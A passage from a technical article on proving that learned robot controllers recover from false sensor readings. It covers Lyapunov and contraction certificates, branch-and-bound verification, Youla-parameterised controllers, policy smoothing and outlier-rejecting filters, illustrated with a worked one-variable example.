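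A false reading adds 0.9δ to the next e and leaves the next x unchanged. A certificate based only on x would therefore show no displacement at that step, even though the memory is about to cause several wrong actions.

One suitable Lyapunov function is V = |x| + k|e|, with k above 1. With k = 3.5, V at least halves at every step, but a false reading adds 3.15δ to it. If the loop starts at rest with a correct estimate and S is the set where V ≤ 1.43, the proof covers errors of up to 0.45. With k = 1.2, the proof covers errors of up to 1.32 but guarantees that V falls by only about 12 per cent per step. Both certificates are valid for the same loop, so the choice of k is a tradeoff between faster guaranteed recovery and a larger permitted error.

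Yang and colleagues build their certificates from the state and the estimator's error. They train a controller, an estimator and, for some systems, V together as neural networks. They assume that only the starting state is uncertain, so their published guarantees don't cover false readings. But a false reading gives the loop a new state and a new estimate, and if the two together lie in the certified set, the existing proof covers the rest of the run. To cover single errors, an engineer would still need to bound how far the false reading first moves the state and the estimate. That bound must include two effects of the reading, because the controller uses the latest reading directly as well as through the estimate.

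### Learning V and checking every state

A Lyapunov function is easy to guess for a system whose state is a single number, but not for a robot. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as V. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) is an influential early example. Training penalises the network at sampled states where V isn't positive or doesn't fall. A *falsifier* then searches for more states that violate either condition and adds them to the training data.

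In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues extend this method with an adversary that changes masses, lengths or friction to simulate errors in the model. They note that a penalty on samples cannot guarantee that the conditions hold at every state. A search that finds no violations can't do so either, unless it is exhaustive.

The method can also fail more simply, when the target is not an equilibrium. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), this happened in the 2019 paper because its controller did not have to give the correct action at the target, so the proof of convergence was unsound. Yang and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct action for that point.

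To cover infinitely many states, a verifier usually divides S into boxes and calculates one bound for each box. In the one-number example, suppose a box runs from x = 0.5 to x = 1. In this box, 1.2x is at most 1.2 and the action is at most −0.35, so the next state is at most 0.85. V is at least 0.5 before the step, so the change in V is at most +0.35, which doesn't prove that V falls. The bound is loose because it combines the largest value of 1.2x with the weakest action, and no single x produces both.

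Halving the box tightens the bound. For x between 0.75 and 1, the change in V is at most −0.075, so V falls throughout that half. The bound for the other half is +0.05, which is too loose to settle whether V falls there, but splitting that half again gives two quarters in which V does fall throughout. This method is called *branch and bound*. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that both groups use, replaces these constant bounds with sloping ones and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

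Near the target, the boxes must be very small. In this example, a box passes only if its outer end is less than 1.42 times as far from zero as its inner end, so no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small area around the target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) points out that the remaining check can prove practical stability, but not convergence to the target.

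The proof must also show that the state stays close to the target once it enters the omitted area. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues gives conditions under which every run from the certified set enters a small inner set and stays there. For the iron ball, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also checks the linear approximation near the target, in which all displacements shrink to zero.

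Ledesma Martin and Pauli also use networks whose design guarantees some properties of V. One type, PLNet, guarantees that V is positive away from the target and lies between two multiples of the squared distance to it. PLNet also limits how much the square root of V can change when the state moves. If the square root of V replaces V in the condition, this limit supplies the constant ℓ without further checking, which could be useful for false readings.

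*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that ReLU networks, a common type, consist of flat pieces. The lowest value on a flat piece is at a corner, so a verifier can confirm that V is positive at every state by checking only the corners. Hyperlyve lists the pieces, then uses branch and bound within each one to check that V falls. In one example with eight neurons, it found 16 pieces. Ten of them contained violations, which became new training data.

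Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete. Checking that a given state violates the conditions is easy, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out all such states in every case. Their method assumes smooth equations of motion, which excludes models with sudden foot impacts.

A proof can also be about a simplified system. The Lyapunov test problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the physics of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A proof for that network applies to a real quadrotor only if the difference between the two is bounded.

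### How large the verified systems are

The table shows the main results of Yang and colleagues and of the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues. For controllers with an estimator, the number of variables includes the estimator's errors. All the quadrotors are simulated.

| System | Variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | Proof of return to the target | 94 seconds |
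| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | Proof of return to the target | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | Proof of return to the target | 8.9 hours |
| Cart-pole in continuous time | 4 | Proof of return to a small set around the target | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor in continuous time | 6 | Proof that the state never leaves a set | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor in continuous time | 12 | Over a million sampled runs returned, but no proof | – |

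For the 12-variable quadrotor, every sampled run from the set returned to the target, but a longer search often still found states where V didn't fall. These violations leave recovery unproved, though the quadrotor wouldn't necessarily crash from those states, because V may be a poor choice.

Better training can make the certified region much larger. On the cart-pole, Li and colleagues certified a region with more than 330 times the volume of the best earlier one. The cart-pole's state has four dimensions, so this is equivalent to making the region about four times as wide in each. The controllers also differed, so the increase doesn't only reflect a less conservative certificate.

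The Control Suite's walker has 18 state variables. If a verifier had to divide each variable's range into ten parts, it would have 10¹⁸ boxes to check, which would take about 32 years at a billion boxes a second. Branch and bound avoids most of that work when large boxes pass without being split, but the walker's feet repeatedly hit the ground, and these impacts make large boxes less likely to pass. With Dreamer V3, the set of states to check would also have to include the controller's memory, which contains thousands of numbers.

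### Proving a return to the same trajectory

A Lyapunov function with one target proves that runs end up in the same place, but doesn't directly limit the distance between them on the way. *Contraction* does. A closed loop is contracting on a set if the distance between any two runs there shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ below 1 at every step:

d(x(t+1), y(t+1)) ≤ ρ · d(x(t), y(t))

If two runs differ only in that one has a false reading, and both stay in the set, the displacement between them after n steps is at most ρ^(n−1)bLδ. For the one-number system within |x| ≤ 1.43, this bound is 0.7δ · 0.5^(n−1).

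*Incremental input-to-state stability* extends the guarantee to continuing errors. It limits the distance between two runs by the difference between their starting states, which matters less and less over time, and by the difference between the errors they receive. In the example, each new error e(t) adds at most 0.7|e(t)| to the distance, so

d(t+1) ≤ 0.5d(t) + 0.7|e(t)|

After a single false reading, the distance falls to zero. If readings are wrong by up to 0.1 at every step, the distance settles at no more than 0.14.

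With the actuator at its limit, the distance between two nearby states grows by 20 per cent per step, so the loop isn't contracting there in the ordinary sense. It can still contract under a measure of distance that depends on position. One such measure counts a small gap as a third larger for each extra step that the state needs to get back to 1.43. Each step multiplies the gap by 1.2 but brings the state one step closer to 1.43, which divides the weight by 1.33, so the weighted distance shrinks to 0.9 of its previous size. The weight grows without bound as x approaches 5, so this measure works on any set that stops short of 5. Two runs can therefore move apart in ordinary distance, as they did after the false reading at x = 3, even though a proof guarantees that they will come together.

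Learning methods for contraction also train a network to provide such a position-dependent measure of distance. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) does this for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The final check is on a ten-by-ten table of numbers, each known only to lie within a range. Testing every combination of extreme values would require 2¹⁰⁰ checks, but a mathematical result reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation.

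Such a proof can succeed or fail depending on the order of the calculation. Harapanahalli and colleagues give two formulas that are equal for every exact input. When the inputs are ranges, one formula gives a result between −5.75 and 1.5, and the other between −5 and 0. Only the second formula can be used to prove contraction, because the proof needs a result that is never positive.

Their bound on the distance holds only while both runs, and a shortest path between them, stay in the certified region, which the method doesn't prove. To prove recovery from a false reading, an engineer would also need a set of states that runs can't leave, such as one from a Lyapunov function. The tutorial by Li and colleagues first certifies such a set and then checks that pairs of nearby states in it move closer together. The second check is harder because describing a pair takes twice as many numbers as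 describing a single state.

Contraction is also the wrong guarantee for some robots. If a control loop's rules don't change with time and the loop is contracting on a suitable set that runs can't leave, all runs in that set converge to a single equilibrium, so a walking robot would stop walking. A walking controller can be contracting if it follows a reference motion on a fixed schedule, and it then also restores the timing after an error. Harapanahalli and colleagues construct this kind of tracking controller for a planned flight.

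For a gait without a schedule, an engineer can evaluate the Lyapunov function V at one point in each stride. For the eight-spoked wheel, V can be the gap between the wheel's squared speed and its steady value. This gap halves at every footfall, which proves that the wheel returns to the same gait as long as it keeps rolling, but doesn't limit how far the timing can shift.

### Quadratic constraints

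An engineer can replace a network with inequalities that its output always satisfies, instead of checking it box by box. For example, a ReLU unit's output is between zero and its input. Inequalities of this kind, written with squares and products, are called *quadratic constraints*. If V falls for every function that satisfies them, it also falls for the network.

In the one-number example, the limited controller satisfies this constraint: for |x| up to c, with c at least 1.43, the action is −kx for some k between 1/c and 0.7. The next state is (1.2 − k)x, so |x| falls for every permitted k if 1.2 − 1/c is below 1. This gives c < 5, which is the exact region of attraction, and the proof uses no boxes.

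In a larger system, the result is usually more conservative, because the constraints also permit many functions other than the network. The search for V becomes a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. The method works best when the physics is linear apart from a few terms with known bounds. It can include an unknown actuator lag or a sensor error as another bounded input. It then limits the total effect of a false reading, as the worst-case ratio did for linear loops.

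The size of the network is a problem for semidefinite programming, since in the usual formulation every neuron adds a row to the matrix that the program has to check. Li and colleagues list semidefinite programming among the methods that typically scale poorly, partly because these methods make little use of graphics processors.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another option is to restrict training to controllers already proven to recover. The *Youla parameterisation* does this for linear systems. It starts with a controller and estimator that stabilise the system, then adds a learned part, Q. Q's only input is r, the difference between the actual reading and the estimator's prediction.

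With an exact linear model, the estimator subtracts the effect of every action, including those from Q. In the one-number system with an estimator, the error still follows e(t+1) = 0.3e(t), whatever Q does. Q therefore can't influence its own input, r, so it can't create a feedback loop that amplifies errors. After one false reading δ, r takes the values δ, −0.9δ, −0.27δ, −0.081δ and so on. If Q's output decays to zero whenever its input does, its extra actions fade and the state returns.

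Q can be a large network with memory, as long as training keeps it stable. A *recurrent equilibrium network* is designed for this. Its layers can feed into each other within a single time step, and its output is computed by solving the resulting equations. A formula converts freely chosen parameters into weights that satisfy a contraction condition, so the network stays contracting after every training step without a separate check.

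Because the guarantee comes from algebra, a verifier doesn't need to search the state space, and the size of Q doesn't limit the proof. The method still needs a base controller with its own proof, and a walker's foot impacts make that proof difficult to obtain. For linear systems, Youla controllers include every linear controller that stabilises the system, so restricting the choice to them doesn't exclude a good one.

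The proof also depends on the model's accuracy. If the actuator is m times as strong as in the estimator's model, the error in the example becomes e(t+1) = 0.3e(t) + (1 − m)u(t). Q's actions now affect its own input, and a sufficiently strong Q can make the loop unstable. Actuator limits can also cause instability if the system is unstable without control. The estimator can account for the limit, but Q may use up the force that the base controller needs, so stability is no longer guaranteed for every stable Q.

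### Certificates for reward

*Policy smoothing* guarantees a minimum level of reward without a model or a Lyapunov function. The controller adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. A false reading shifts the mean of the noisy observation by δ at one step. If δ is small compared with σ, a true and a false reading produce noisy observations with almost the same distribution, so the rest of the run can't depend much on which reading occurred.

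Suppose the robot reaches a chosen score with probability p when all readings are correct. With one false reading, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 91 per cent if δ equals σ, 63 per cent if it is twice σ, and 25 per cent if it is three times σ.

The formula also covers several errors in one episode if δ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The guarantee is the same whether an adversary puts this total into one large error or spreads it over many small ones.

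An engineer can estimate p by running the controller, so the number of state variables doesn't matter, and foot impacts cause no difficulty. If 299 runs from random starting states all reach the score, p is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. This makes smoothing practical for a walker, but the guarantee is weaker than that of a Lyapunov function. It is a probability over the starting states and the noise, so it guarantees little for any particular state. It also covers only the score, and a robot that falls late in an episode might still have earned enough reward to reach it.

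The policy must also perform well with the added noise at every step. Covering larger errors requires more noise, which may lower p. Removing a rare, very large false reading before the policy uses it may be better.

### Rejecting implausible readings

Most of these certificates need a limit on δ, but a broken sensor can report almost anything. A filter can supply the limit by comparing each reading with a prediction from the model. If the two differ by more than a threshold g, the controller uses the prediction instead. Either way, the value the controller uses is wrong by at most g plus the prediction's error.

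In the one-number example, suppose the prediction is within 0.1 of the true state and the threshold g is 0.9. The controller then never acts on a value that is wrong by more than 1. This is below the limit of 1.02, which applies throughout S if the model is exact. A model error of 0.1 per step lowers the limit to 0.88, so g can be at most 0.78. With that threshold, no single false reading, however large, can push the state out of S.

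However, a surprising reading can be true. Suppose a push moves the state from 0 to 4. Without the filter, the controller recovers. With the filter, the first reading after the push looks like a sensor fault, so the controller does nothing and the state grows to 4.8. If the controller accepts the next reading, the state falls to 4.76 and slowly recovers. If it rejects that reading too, the state reaches 5.76 and can't return.

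After k rejected readings, the system can recover only from pushes smaller than 5/1.2^k. The limit is 4.17 after one rejection, 3.47 after two and 2.01 after five. A filter that always relied on its prediction would eventually lose control of the system after any push larger than the threshold.

The filter therefore has to start accepting surprising readings after some time, and if a sensor fault lasts longer than that, the filter will accept the faulty readings too. A single sensor isn't enough if faults can last longer than the system can go without correct readings, so the designer needs to know both times. A second sensor can help distinguish a push from a fault, but only if the filter uses it at the right moment, which the filter on Qantas Flight 72 did not do.

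A gentler filter limits the influence of a surprising reading instead of rejecting it. Suppose the controller moves its prediction towards the reading by at most 0.9. After the push to 4, it first acts as if the state were 0.9, then 1.35, then 1.58. The state goes through 4.17, 4.06 and 3.87, then returns to zero. But every large false reading now has some effect. If the system is at rest, one such reading moves the state by 0.63, and the prediction is still slightly wrong at the next step.

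Both filters store a prediction, so the controller now has memory, and the certificate has to include that memory. The filters also need a model that predicts accurately at least one time step ahead. For a walker, this may be hardest when a foot lands, because the joint speeds change suddenly and a true reading can look like a fault. A wider threshold at those moments would avoid rejecting true readings, but it would also let larger false readings through.
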